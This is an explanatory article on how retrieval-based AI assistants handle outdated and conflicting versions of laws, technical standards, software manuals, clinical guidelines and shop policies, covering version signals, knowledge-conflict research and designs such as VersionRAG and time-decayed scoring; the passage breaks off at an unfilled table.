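# How AI assistants should handle outdated and conflicting versions of authoritative documents

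## What makes a document out of date, and why the newest one is not always right

Laws, clinical guidelines, company policies and software manuals change, but the old versions usually remain on websites, in archives and in companies' document stores for staff and customers. An AI assistant that looks things up before it answers can therefore find two official texts that disagree. It then has to work out which one applies and how much to tell the person who asked about the disagreement.

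An authoritative document is one whose issuer has the standing to settle the question it covers. A tax authority's page on filing deadlines is authoritative, while a newspaper article about them is not, however accurate it may be. Most advice on conflicting sources concerns credibility, which is of little use when both texts come from the same issuer. They differ instead in when each applied and to whom.

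### How an assistant comes to hold two versions

A language model learns from a fixed body of text, and this learning stops at a date called its training cutoff. The knowledge it gains from training is its training memory, which research papers call parametric knowledge. For newer or more specific information, developers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from both those passages and its training memory.

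The British government's GOV.UK Chat is a system of this kind, as *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains. According to the tool's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), its database holds a subset of the pages on GOV.UK, converted into a numerical format that allows fast search by meaning. Each answer links to relevant pages so that users can check it. A general-purpose assistant does much the same, but searches the web instead of a database.

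The model may read a copy of a page that is older than the page itself. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own websites, asked commercial AI search services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new text after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's services kept giving the old text for a day or more. The researchers then tested 90 public homepages that change often, and found that 65% of Anthropic's answers drew on a copy more than an hour old and 7% on one more than a week old. They chose those homepages to confirm the laboratory result, so the percentages are not estimates for the web as a whole. An assistant can therefore keep repeating an error for some time after the publisher corrects the page, with nothing in the answer to show the copy's age.

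Researchers call a disagreement between such sources a knowledge conflict. A survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024), sorted these conflicts into three kinds according to where the two sides sit, and papers such as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still use its terms:

- **Inter-context conflict:** two retrieved documents contradict each other. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists outdated documents among the causes, next to noise and deliberate misinformation.
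- **Context-memory conflict:** a document contradicts the model's training memory. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in *When Facts Change*, study the case in which the fact changed after the training cutoff, so that the document is right and the memory is old. The reverse also happens, when a search turns up a text older than what the model learned.
- **Intra-memory conflict:** the model gives different answers to similar questions, primarily, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) puts it, because its training data disagree. A model that has read the manuals for two releases of the same program may well have learned both.

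A company can remove an old policy from its document store, but it cannot delete that policy from what a model learned in training. Instead, it has to give the model the right document and hope that the model relies on it.

### The dates that matter

A document is superseded when a later version replaces all or part of it for new cases. Legislators often amend one section of an act and leave the rest in force, and last year's rules usually still apply to last year's tax return.

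The publication date is the day the issuer releases a text. The effective date is the day its rules begin to apply, which may be weeks or months later so that people can prepare. The validity period is the time during which a version governs, and some papers call its end the validity boundary. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) proposes a design for document stores that includes this distinction. Each passage is stored with the times of its creation and last update, a separate start and end of validity, and a link to any passage it supersedes.

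Web pages also carry a "last updated" date, which is the least informative date of all. The government's help page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) was last updated on 20 March 2026, when, according to its change log, someone added that users can find the tool in the GOV.UK app. The date alone doesn't show whether the rules changed or someone made an edit like this one.

### Two customers and three texts

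An invented example shows how these dates can differ. An online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from the shop's own documents. The shop is the assistant's operator, meaning the business or developer that deploys an assistant and writes its standing instructions. Three of the shop's documents cover returns.

| Text | Date on the text | Time allowed for returns | Purchases covered |
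|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Published January 2024 | 30 days | Those made before 1 March 2026 |
| Policy B | Published 15 February 2026 | 60 days | Those made from 1 March 2026 |
| Help page C | "Last updated 2 April 2026" | 30 days | None stated |

Help page C is a short summary written when A was the only policy. On 2 April 2026 a web designer changed its layout, which updated the date stamp. Policy A gives no end date. Its validity period ends only because of a provision in B, so a reader who has only A cannot know that it ends.

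On 10 April 2026, two customers ask the assistant whether they can return a purchase. The first bought an item on 20 February, 49 days earlier. B covers only purchases made from 1 March onward, so A applies, and the customer has missed its 30-day limit. The second bought an item on 2 March, 39 days earlier, so B applies and the customer can still return it within the 60 days allowed.

If the assistant follows the rule "use the newest policy", it applies B and tells the first customer yes. The customer posts the goods back and the shop refuses the refund. The rule "use the newest policy published by the day of purchase" also fails, because B was published five days before 20 February. The assistant gets the right result only if it uses the effective date.

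Suppose instead that the assistant trusts the page with the latest stamp, which is help page C. It tells the second customer that the limit is 30 days, and the customer loses a right the shop had granted. For this customer, C is a distractor, a retrieved document that points to a wrong answer. The same rule happens to give the first customer the correct answer, so a developer who tested the assistant only on that customer would not notice the problem.

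Both rules are forms of recency bias, which means favouring a text because it carries a newer date, whether or not it applies. (Models may not behave this way, since a date on its own barely changes their answers.) Choosing the newest text is a reasonable first guess. The last purchases under A, on 28 February, reached their limit on 30 March, so from then on the answer under A is always no, and fewer customers will ask about it each week. In fields such as tax or contract law, though, old cases stay open for years, so preferring the newest text will keep producing errors.

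A page much like help page C has already misled the public. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. The AI summary above the results gave £13 online or £40 by post. The fee had been £100 online and £124 by post since 1 February 2026, and the main guidance page had the correct figures. The summary had drawn on an unmaintained GOV.UK page that happened to mention charities. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) found 150 guidance pages with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time.

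Di Tunno has also seen AI tools present figures from old press releases as current. A press release is a harder case than an abandoned help page because nobody needs to correct it. It was accurate on the date it carries, but it does not govern anything now.

### Which text governs, and what to tell the user

Choosing the governing text and deciding what to tell the user are separate tasks, and an assistant can succeed at one and fail at the other. The documents and the facts of the case determine which text governs. In the example, the relevant fact is the date of purchase, and there is a definite answer for both customers regardless of what the assistant tells them.

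The assistant has more discretion over what to tell each customer. The first may well have seen "60 days" on the shop's website, so a bare "no, the limit is 30 days" will look like a mistake even though it is correct. Adding that the 60 days apply to purchases from 1 March would clear that up. The second customer needs only a yes, though mentioning the outdated help page might spare them some confusion if they see it later.

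The assistant would fail in a different way if it told the second customer that the limit might be 30 or 60 days and that they should check. This is hedging, which means expressing doubt or listing several answers when the evidence supports one. The documents are enough to determine the limit, so the assistant would be leaving the customer to do its work.

Sometimes the assistant cannot tell from the documents alone which policy applies. If a customer gives no purchase date, the assistant has to ask for it. If the shop had published B without an effective date, the assistant could not tell which policy covered the first customer, and it would be right to defer, leaving the decision to the shop's staff. When B's dates are clearly stated, deferring is closer to hedging.

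### How often assistants cite stale pages

A sound measurement of how often assistants cite outdated pages would need a sample of real questions, the pages an assistant cited for each, and a judgment on whether a later text had replaced each page by the day the assistant answered. The published figures measure related things instead.

The most closely related evidence comes from BrightEdge, a search-optimisation company, which reviewed pages at six major US retailers that ChatGPT cited between June and August 2026. It found outdated information on 10% of the cited holiday pages (MediaPost, *10% Of ChatGPT-Cited Holiday Pages Carry Outdated Information*, 2026). The figure is weak evidence about anything beyond those shops, because holiday pages go out of date faster than most, six retailers are a small sample, and BrightEdge has a commercial interest in the problem.

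*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) more carefully measures how often answers, rather than pages, are out of date. It tested seven model configurations with a search tool on 225 facts that had changed since 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models. When a model answered from the snippets in the search results without opening any page, 6.4% of its answers were out of date. When it opened a page and cited it, 1.3% were. Adding the paper's counts gives 112 stale answers out of 2,988, or 3.7%. Every fact had recently changed, which makes errors likelier than in ordinary use, but the correct page was always within the model's reach, which makes them less likely.

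One of their cases shows that an issuer's own website can contain outdated information. On 8 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that he was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Citations can also go out of date after an answer appears. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) rechecked pages that AI answer systems had cited in 2023. Of the citations that could be checked, 5.8% led to a live page that no longer supported the claim, and 16.0% of the cited addresses no longer served the cited content. The 5.8% would have been 21.9% if it had counted every page that loaded without an error code, including block notices and parked domains.

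These numbers describe pages that changed after the systems cited them, which is not the systems' fault. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) examines a collection of published legal answers, a third of which now cite at least one law that is no longer in force. It separates laws that were in force when the answer was published from laws that had already lapsed, and only citing the second kind was the writer's mistake. A measurement of AI assistants would need the same distinction.

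The largest surveys don't measure outdated information separately either. The European Broadcasting Union's study of AI assistants and news (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy issues in 20% of answers, a category that includes both outdated information and invented details. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the age of cited pages. For consumer electronics, the median was 62 to 90 days across three AI services, compared with 130 for Google's results. For cars, it was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493.

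Newer pages are less likely to have been superseded, other things being equal, but age is a poor guide to whether a page is still valid. In the shop's document store, the two-year-old policy was right for the first customer, while the help page with an eight-day-old date stamp was wrong for the second. A page's age is also often unavailable. The researchers' software could extract a date from between 43% and 93% of the pages the AI services cited, depending on the service and the topic.

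## How publishers mark which version is in force

An assistant needs to rely on the marks publishers use to show whether a text still applies, rather than on the page's age. Legislatures, standards bodies, software projects, medical societies and website owners each have their own marks. Some are fields in a record that software can read directly. Others are written in prose, and many are on a different page from the text they qualify.

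### Legislation

Under section 4 of the UK's *Interpretation Act 1978*, an Act comes into force at the start of the day it specifies or, if it specifies none, the day it receives Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval. Lawyers call this commencement. Many Acts let a minister set the day in a commencement order. The government made the *Welfare Reform Act 2012 (Commencement No. 21) Order 2015* almost three years after Parliament passed the Act, and the number in the title indicates how gradually the Act took effect. Nobody could have worked out from the text passed in 2012 which sections applied to a given benefit claim. Some legislation counts time from "the commencement of this section" without giving a calendar date, though ministers can insert the date afterwards.

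Repeal ends an Act or part of one, but courts may go on applying the old law for years. Under section 16 of the Interpretation Act, unless the repealing Act shows a different intention, people keep the rights and liabilities they acquired under the old law, and courts can still punish offences committed against it. Under section 17, a provision that Parliament repeals and replaces stays in force until its replacement starts. An assistant that filters out everything labelled "repealed" will therefore miss the governing text for some questions. More rarely, Parliament repeals a repealing Act. Under section 15, this does not bring back the original law unless the new Act expressly revives it.

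Individual Acts add their own exceptions. A saving provision usually preserves the old rule for certain cases, and a transitional provision governs the changeover, for example for applications made before the new rule began.

The National Archives publishes much of this as data on legislation.gov.uk, the official site for UK legislation. Besides the text as Parliament first passed it, the site holds dated versions of most Acts, normally a new one for each day an amendment or commencement took effect. A program can request the text for a particular day by putting the date in the web address. The site also marks the end of a version's validity more plainly than most publishers do. For example, the page for Part 12 of the *Armed Forces Act 2006* as it stood on 28 March 2009 carries the label "Version Superseded: 31/10/2009".

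The site also keeps a structured record of every change. According to its documentation page *Effects (amendments and commencements)*, each record lists the type of change, the affecting and affected provisions, the dates on which it takes effect, the parts of the UK it covers and any savings. The record does not contain the new wording or machine-readable instructions for inserting it. For most changes to the wording, an editor reads the amending Act and alters the text. A program can detect that a saving exists, but it has to interpret its wording to find out whose case it covers.

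The site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* set a target of adding each amendment to the text within three months of its coming into force, though most go in much sooner and over 99% of Acts are up to date. Until then, a "Changes to Legislation" box lists amendments not yet added. The box is typically updated four to eight weeks after new legislation arrives, so an amendment that takes effect as soon as Parliament passes it may be missing from both the text and the box. The dated versions do not show the box. Most types of secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, are on the site only as first made, although editors now keep those from 2018 onward up to date. An older regulation may therefore look complete but lack years of amendments.

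Comparing two versions word by word can miss changes too. The site's *Glossary* defines a "non-textual amendment", in which a later law changes the meaning or scope of a provision without changing its wording. The law can also differ by place. Section 3 of the Dogs Act 1906 has had separate versions for Scotland and for England and Wales since 1992. Parliament's repeal of it took effect in England and Wales in April 2008, but the section remains in force in Scotland, so an assistant needs to know which jurisdiction a question concerns before it can say whether section 3 is in force.

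When a program downloads a whole Act for a given date, the file includes sections that were not in force on that date, each with an attribute such as "Prospective" or "Repealed". If a developer converts the file to plain text for a document store, those attributes are lost and every section looks equally valid.

### When two laws collide

All these marks depend on the later law naming the provision it changes. When a legislature passes a law that contradicts an older one without mentioning it, courts turn to two old maxims, that later law displaces earlier law (*lex posterior*) and that specific law displaces general law (*lex specialis*).

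In the classic English case *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), Mr Justice Avory held that when two Acts cannot stand together, the later one impliedly repeals the earlier. The US Supreme Court declined to find an implied repeal in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. A lower court ruled that the 1972 law had implicitly ended the preference. The Supreme Court reversed because a specific statute survives a later general one unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. It also noted that Congress had created two more such preferences three months after passing the 1972 law.

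A specific rule does not always override a later one. In *Sawkill v Highways England* (2020), a landowner near Stonehenge argued that the highways authority should have used a 2008 survey power made specifically for projects like its own, instead of a general power from 2016. According to Landmark Chambers' summary, the judge rejected the argument and held that the general power covered the authority's pumping tests. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) accepts both the maxim that specific law prevails over general law and the maxim that later law prevails over earlier law, and concludes that context must decide between them. It finds the maxim on later law strongest between treaties that belong to the same system of rules, such as two trade agreements with linked institutions. Between a trade treaty and an environmental one, the later date may not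 matter.

A law's constitutional status can also affect whether a later Act repeals it. *Constitutional Statutes* quotes Lord Justice Laws, who argued in the *Thoburn* case of 2002 that later Acts cannot impliedly repeal constitutional ones such as the Human Rights Act. The UK Supreme Court limited that idea in 2023. In a passage that Majewski (2023) reproduces in *Re Allister*, the court called the debate about constitutional statutes academic where Parliament has spoken clearly, since express words in a later statute can modify rights from an earlier one.

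An assistant can therefore say with some confidence which text governs when the later law names the earlier one. If two laws only appear to conflict, the maxims help it explain the problem, but a court must decide which law applies. The database will probably not help, because editors build its records from the words of the new Act, which do not state an implied repeal, so the older law can remain online without any warning.

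### Technical standards

The internet's technical standards appear in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). The wording of an RFC stays fixed after publication, and any replacement gets a new number. The new document's header lists the old number in an "Obsoletes" field, as in the *RFC Style Guide* by Flanagan and Ginoza (2014). The old file can't be updated to link to its replacement, so that link has to go on the old RFC's web page.

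RFC 2616 defined version 1.1 of HTTP, the web's protocol, in 1999. Its text file names the RFC that it made obsolete, but not the six RFCs that replaced it in 2014 or the set that replaced those in 2022. If a company saved the file in its document store, the file still looks like a current standard, and a model that has only the file has no way to detect that it is outdated.

"Updates", the other field, is harder to use. Kuehlewind and Krishnan (2026), in *Definition of new tags for relations between RFCs*, point out that it has no clear definition and that RFC authors use it for several purposes. A machine that finds "Updated by" on an RFC can tell that a related document exists, but not whether a programmer has to follow it. In an earlier version of the proposal, posted with the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops these standards), they suggested replacing the field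 with three: "Amends" for mandatory changes, "Extends" for optional additions, and "See Also" for other related documents. Their proposal was still an individual draft in July 2026, so the ambiguity remains. "Obsoletes" can also be unclear because, according to another draft posted with the IETF, the new RFC may replace only parts of the old one.

Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) put the year of the edition in a standard's name and list old editions as withdrawn. A withdrawn edition can still apply, because by ISO's convention a reference that includes the year means that edition only, while a reference without a year means the latest. A supplier whose contract cites a 2008 edition by year has to meet the 2008 text, even if that edition has since been withdrawn.

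### Software

Many software projects number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning, which uses three-part numbers such as 2.4.1. Developers raise the first number when they make a change that can break existing programs, the second when they add compatible features, and the third when they only fix errors. They must not alter a release after publishing it. A program can compare two version numbers to determine which release is later and whether moving between them is risky, but it must compare the parts as numbers, because a text comparison would put 2.10 before 2.9.

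Version numbers don't always follow the order of release dates. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the programming language Python, whose developers released 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 on the same day. The documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. This happens because projects keep fixing old releases after newer ones come out. None of these manuals replaces the others for people still using those versions, so the right manual is the one for the version the user runs. An assistant with access to the user's project can look that version up. Otherwise it has to ask or state which version its answer assumes.

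The same paper describes a retrieval failure involving PyTorch, a library for machine learning. Version 2.1 added a setting called *bias* to one component. When the researchers asked about the setting in version 2.0, which lacks it, an ordinary retrieval system ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, below pages that describe the setting.

Changelogs, the lists of changes that developers publish with each release, should make such differences easy to find, but they depend on someone remembering to write the entry. Stuhlmann and colleagues describe a feature of the TensorRT-LLM library that appears in the manual from one pre-release onward, though no page records that it was new. A reader can find out when it arrived only by comparing that manual with the previous one. Version labels are easier to recover. Where they were missing from file names and headers, the researchers had a language model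 extract them from the text, and the accuracy of their system's answers changed by no more than three percentage points.

A deprecation notice warns that developers intend to remove a feature. The feature works until they do, so an assistant would be wrong to tell a user that it no longer exists, and equally wrong to recommend it for a new project. Projects also interpret version numbers differently. Python deprecated its packaging tool *distutils* in version 3.10 and removed it in 3.12, although semantic versioning reserves such removals for a change in the first number. A program that assumed Python followed semantic versioning would have classed the upgrade as safe.

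### Medicine

As evidence accumulates, clinical guidelines often go out of date before anyone has written a replacement, so some issuers set an expiry rule in advance. The American College of Physicians treats its guidelines as withdrawn five years after publication, or earlier if it issues an update. A machine could easily apply this rule, but only if it has read the notice, which is easy to miss in a journal article whose recommendations have no other expiry mark. The College no longer vouches for guidelines past the five-year limit, though their advice may still be correct.

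Partial updates cause more trouble. In 2019, American heart associations published a "focused update" of their 2014 guideline on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It revised some recommendations and left the rest in force, so doctors needed both documents until a full replacement appeared in 2023. An assistant that kept only the update would have lost most of the guidance, and one that kept both without linking them might have quoted a 2014 recommendation that the update had changed.

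England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) edits its guidelines directly and dates individual recommendations. A label such as "[2012, amended 2018]" means that experts last reviewed the evidence in 2012 and that NICE changed the recommendation in 2018. The date on the front of the guideline is therefore less useful than these labels for judging a single recommendation. The labels help an AI assistant as long as they stay attached to the recommendations they describe, which depends on how the developer splits the document.

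### Web pages

Company policies and government help pages rarely have version numbers, so an assistant has to rely on metadata that any web page can carry. A site can use hidden markup to state when it published and last modified a page. This markup uses Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines read. Web servers can also send a "Last-Modified" date with the page. Either date may reflect only a new layout, as with help page C. Someone may also change the rule without updating the date. On GOV.UK, the public date stays the same if editors class a change as minor. Schema.org has a property for whether a text is in force, but it belongs to the vocabulary for legislation, and an online shop has no obvious equivalent.

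A canonical link is a line of markup that gives the preferred address among several pages with the same or nearly the same content. Search engines use it to avoid showing duplicates. It marks a preferred copy but doesn't indicate that one text has replaced another. Software projects sometimes add canonical links from old releases' manuals to the newest one. This suits most searchers, but it can make the correct manual harder to find for users of an older release.

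When a British department withdraws a page, GOV.UK keeps it online under a banner that gives the date and often the reason or a link to the replacement. Readers can hardly miss this, but a retrieval system that stores the page in short passages may well separate the banner from the paragraph it warns about.

The Memento protocol, which Herbert Van de Sompel and colleagues published as RFC 7089 in 2013, is a standard method for finding past versions of web pages. A program sends a page's address and a date, in a field called "Accept-Datetime", to a service called a TimeGate. The TimeGate redirects the program to an archived copy from close to that date, and the reply includes the copy's own date in a field called "Memento-Datetime". The program can also request a TimeMap, which lists the archived copies and their dates. The Internet Archive, among others, supports the protocol.

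The date on a web archive's copy is normally the day the archive saved the page. The copy shows what the publisher displayed that day, which may have been a policy that was not yet, or no longer, in force. The nearest copy may also come from after the date in question, and pages behind a login usually have no copy. Still, comparing copies is one of the few ways to detect unannounced edits and redated pages without the publisher's help.

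| Signal | What it means | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Commencement date | The day a law starts to apply | It is in a separate order, or differs by section |
| Repeal, with savings | The law has ended for new cases | Old cases lose their governing text |
| Point-in-time text | The wording on a given day | Pending changes and changes of meaning are missing |
| "Obsoletes" | A newer standard replaces this one | The old file has no link forward |
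| "Updates" | A related standard exists | It is unclear whether following it is mandatory |
| Version number | The order of releases | The assistant picks the newest, not the user's |
| Deprecation notice | Developers plan to remove a feature | The assistant treats it as already gone |
| Guideline expiry or recommendation date | When the issuer last stood behind the advice | A partial update covers only some of it |
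| Modified date | Someone changed the page | The rule is the same, or changed without a new date |
| Canonical link | The preferred copy of a page | It hides older versions that still apply |
| Archive banner | The publisher has withdrawn the page | A retrieved passage lacks the banner |
| Memento date | When an archive saved the page | The policy on display was not in force |

The online shop's documents carry few of these marks. Suppose its staff put a "withdrawn" banner on policy A when B takes effect. The banner is accurate for new purchases, but A still covers the customer who bought on 20 February, and an assistant that skips withdrawn pages would apply B and wrongly grant a 60-day return. Numbering the policies 1.0 and 2.0 would show their order but not which one applies to a customer. That depends on the purchase date, much as the manual a programmer needs depends on the installed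 version.

The shop needs a saving provision on Policy A's page, stating that A applies to purchases made before 1 March 2026 and linking to B for later ones. Machine-readable start and end dates for purchases would let software select the right policy without interpreting that sentence. Archived copies of help page C from before and after the 2 April redesign would show that the date stamp changed but the 30-day rule did not. They would not show that the rule was out of date, so the shop should redirect the page to the two policies or delete it.

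## How retrieval mixes versions, and how it can keep them apart

Even when a publisher marks its versions clearly, ordinary retrieval systems take almost no account of version when they rank passages.

### From the document store to the model

A retrieval system cuts its documents in advance into chunks, passages short enough to match a specific question. Stuhlmann and colleagues, whose PyTorch example appeared earlier, used chunks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for the ordinary system in their tests. A chunk from the middle of a policy may contain the rule but not the policy's title, version number or effective date.

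An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model in those tests produces 1,536 numbers per chunk. These numbers are the coordinates of a vector, and texts about the same subject have vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too and compares it with the stored chunks, usually by cosine similarity:

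similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question, d is the embedding of a chunk, and the bars stand for length. The result is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The system sorts the chunks by this number and passes the top few to the model, sometimes after a second program re-orders them. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that collects 20 candidates, re-orders them and passes on five.

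The model never sees the other chunks. If the governing version comes sixth, the model cannot choose it, however well it reasons about dates.

### Why two versions score almost alike

The online shop's policies A and B differ mainly in one number, and both match the topic when a customer asks how long they have to return an item. Xu uses almost the same case, a policy amended from 30 days to 60, and points out that the question is about equally similar to both versions.

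Naming the version in the question does not help much. In the PyTorch case, the 2.0 page ranked last because it never mentions the *bias* setting. The right answer is that 2.0 has no such setting, but the only evidence is the word's absence from the page, which cannot raise the page's similarity score. If a user asks for the setting's default value in 2.0, a model that sees only the later pages will probably answer "True", the default since 2.1.

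Versions of legal texts are even more alike. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) gives the example of Article 219 of the French tax code, which sets the standard rate of corporate income tax. The rate was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022, while the article kept its number and most of its wording. Stuhlmann and colleagues compared two versions of part of the UK's Localism Act 2011, from November 2012 and May 2022. Each file is more than 100 kilobytes, but the law itself differs in only one sub-paragraph. That is an extreme case, since the median pair of neighbouring versions in their collection differs in about a fifth of its lines.

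Outdated passages therefore turn up in search results about as often as current ones. In *HoH* (2025), a benchmark that measures the effect of outdated information, the search components returned outdated passages for more than half of the questions. When they ignored time, they found outdated passages slightly more often than current ones.

Version mixing is worst for questions about the past. Xu invented 60 company policies with four versions each and asked what each policy said on a past date. Ranking by similarity alone put the right version first for only one of the 60 questions. Adding a score that falls almost to zero outside a version's validity period raised this to 43 of the 60. Xu's test matched words instead of embeddings and generated its policies from templates, so the exact figures may not carry over to real documents. The low baseline is unsurprising, though, because a plain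 similarity score doesn't account for the date in the question.

### Storing documents as an ordered series

VersionRAG, a system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built, identifies each document's title and version, then groups the versions of each document into an ordered series, which the researchers call a version lineage. Each chunk is labeled with its document and version.

Grouping is harder when nothing on a document shows which series it belongs to. *GVD* (2026) describes software that splits an incoming guideline into individual rules, then checks what share of them have a counterpart in a stored guideline and what share of the stored guideline's rules have a counterpart in the new one. The two become versions of one document only if both shares are high enough, so a short text does not join a longer one merely because the longer one covers everything in it. That is sensible for guidelines,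 but the rule would probably fail for the shop's help page C. Everything on C appears in policy A, but most of A is missing from C, so the system would file C as a separate document and never mark it as superseded.

VersionRAG also stores the changes between consecutive versions as separate entries called change facts. These changes can be explicit, meaning that a text such as a changelog states them, or implicit, like the arrival of the TensorRT-LLM feature, which no page recorded. Search cannot retrieve implicit changes because no text describes them, so VersionRAG finds them during indexing by comparing neighbouring versions line by line and having a language model describe each difference.

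When a question arrives, a language model classifies it and extracts any document and version it names. The system then takes one of three routes:

- **Questions about content** go to the ordinary similarity search, limited to one version if the question names one.
- **Questions about which versions exist**, such as the latest release of a program, go to the ordered list of versions.
- **Questions about changes** go to the stored change facts.

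Some questions name a feature and ask which version introduced it, such as which release of the Go language added the method *Map.Clear*. Limiting the search to one version would mean guessing the answer in advance. The classifier checks for these questions first. It recognised all 143 of them in the software tests, but it misclassified between 22% and 30% of the questions about changes listed in changelogs, because those usually name a version too.

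For a question about one version's content, VersionRAG uses a hard filter that searches only chunks labeled with that version. A page for version 2.1 can't appear in the results for 2.0, however closely it matches the question. A soft method would add a bonus for the right version, but a strong enough match from the wrong version could still rank higher.

If the classifier extracts the wrong version, a hard filter removes the correct text completely, whereas a soft method might still return it lower in the results. A hard filter also can't help when a question names no version.

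### What the version labels are worth

Stuhlmann and colleagues built two question sets. VersionQA-Software has 869 questions on 882 versions of software manuals and changelogs. VersionQA-Legal has 547 questions on 355 dated versions of parts of five UK Acts, including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. A language model wrote the questions and answers. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 answers and found two wrong and two partly wrong.

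The researchers ran each system with four language models. The results were:

| System | Software questions answered correctly | Legal questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 34.3% to 57.6% | 20.7% to 26.0% |
| VersionRAG without change facts | 78.8% to 87.4% | 64.5% to 70.4% |
| Full VersionRAG | 84.2% to 94.4% | 67.6% to 74.8% |

On the software questions, storing the documents by version and filtering on the labels raised accuracy by 21 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. The change facts added another 5 to 8 points. Nearly all of that gain came from questions about changes, and accuracy on implicit changes fell by 28 points on average without the change facts. About 88% of the failures on change questions were confident wrong answers, such as naming Python 3.7 for a feature added in 3.13.

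VersionRAG stores its series as a graph, a network of linked records, but most of the gain does not depend on the graph. The researchers also tested a plain metadata filter, which classifies the question the same way and then searches an ordinary database for chunks with the right labels. It answered 85.5% of the software questions correctly, against 86.1% for the graph without change facts, a difference small enough to be chance. The comparison used only one model, but a company that already has a document store could probably get most of the benefit by labelling its chunks and filtering on the labels.

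Two other studies also support filtering by date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested software that extracted the relevant date from a question about statutes and searched only the provisions valid on that date. Whether it then searched by embedding or by table of contents made no significant difference, but removing the date filter substantially reduced accuracy. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested assistants on stored facts about people. Systems that filtered by validity never returned an outdated value, while those without the filter did so for 78% to 80% of questions. With the filter on, a simple keyword search did about as well as the specialised system.

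The VersionQA scores do not predict how often a deployed assistant would be right. VersionQA has roughly equal numbers of six kinds of question, four of which depend on versions, and real users probably ask version-dependent questions less often. No lawyer reviewed the legal questions. When a version lacks a feature, the expected answer is only "No information available", which is less useful to a programmer than being told that version 2.0 does not have the setting. Xu's paper of April 2026 cites older results, 58% for ordinary retrieval and 90% for VersionRAG, from an earlier version of the VersionRAG paper.

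### When dates can replace version numbers

A simpler design that ignores version numbers and sorts everything by date fails for software, because an older version can carry a later date, as with the Python manuals. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested an existing system, TG-RAG, that organises facts by year, quarter and month. Given the software manuals, it created 732 records for dates and only 5 for versions, because it did not recognise version numbers as dates. It answered between 34% and 52% of the software questions correctly.

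VersionRAG cannot answer questions like "Which features arrived in the third quarter of 2023?" because it does not link releases to dates. It also assumes that each version has exactly one predecessor, which is not true of projects that maintain several releases in parallel. A document store for software therefore needs to record each release's version number and date, and ideally which release it was based on.

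Dates work better when every document covers a definite period. *T-GRAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for company annual reports that extracts facts into a graph and attaches a year to each one. The system splits a question about several years into one question per year, answers each by searching only that year's facts, and then combines the answers.

The researchers tested T-GRAG on 2,292 questions about Audi's annual reports from 2012 to 2023. On questions about a single year, it beat ordinary retrieval by 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on the language model. On questions about three or more years, the lead was 24 to 39 points, for example 69% against 31% with Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting the question accounted for about 25 points on questions about three or more years, but only about 6 on questions about two years.

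Annual reports are an easy case, however. The 2023 report does not replace the 2022 report, which still gives Audi's deliveries for 2022. The system only has to match the year in the question to the year on the report. For a law or a policy, it also has to know when the text stopped applying, which may not be written in the text itself.

Dates alone may not be enough to keep versions of legal texts apart. VersionQA-Legal identifies each version by the date its text took effect, a format that TG-RAG accepts, but TG-RAG answered only 13% to 32% of the questions correctly. The researchers did not tune TG-RAG for their documents, so a better-adapted date-based system might do well.

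### Scoring by age

The cheapest alternative leaves the documents as they are and gives newer ones a higher score. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, combines similarity and age in one formula:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age ÷ h)

The weight α sets how much similarity counts, and h is the half-life, the number of days it takes for a document's recency score to halve. Grofsky's defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. Others multiply the two parts instead of adding them, which penalizes old documents more. *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ten sample documents and a 30-day half-life. The document most similar to the question, which was 55 days old, ranked third with addition and ninth with multiplication. The agent software OpenClaw also uses a 30-day half-life,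 and the vector database Qdrant lets developers set their own.

To apply the formula to the shop example on 10 April 2026, suppose a question about the time limit for returns has the similarities in the second column and the shop uses Grofsky's defaults.

| Text | Similarity | Age | Value of being new | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
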